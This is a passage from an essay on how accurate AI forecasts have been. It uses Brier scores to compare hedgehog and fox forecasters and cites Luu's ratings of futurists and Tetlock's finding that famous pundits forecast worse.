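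These cases are compatible with the finding because it is about averages. Imagine that in 2022 one hedgehog was 95% sure that scaling would keep working and another was 5% sure, while a fox said 60%. Scaling did keep working, so the Brier scores are 0.0025 for the first hedgehog, 0.9025 for the second and 0.16 for the fox. One hedgehog beat the fox, but the average hedgehog scored 0.45. A person choosing whom to trust in 2022 could not know which hedgehog would be right, and would have done better on average with the fox. After 2022 the first hedgehog's success was evidence for that view, and a good fox would have moved towards it, as Steinhardt did when he raised his forecasts.

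Forecasters who extend trends can also be misled by a big idea. In an earlier study of futurists, Luu gave Patrick Dixon only 10% for accuracy, even though Dixon relied on existing trends and exaggerated them less than most. According to Luu, Alvin Toffler tended to declare a trend important just as it was about to stop. Steve Yegge, a programmer who wrote about his own industry, scored 50%. The trend forecasts that worked for AI extended measured curves over one to four years, while futurists usually extended a description, such as "progress is accelerating", over decades.

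Another reason not to treat the 43 predictions as typical of informed opinion is the fame of the people who made them. Tetlock found that more famous experts made worse forecasts, and he said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that most people in the media want pundits who don't say "on the other hand". Journalists asked Musk when AI would surpass people and published his answer. The 421 people who answered Sage's survey were rarely quoted, though their forecasts were much more accurate on most questions.
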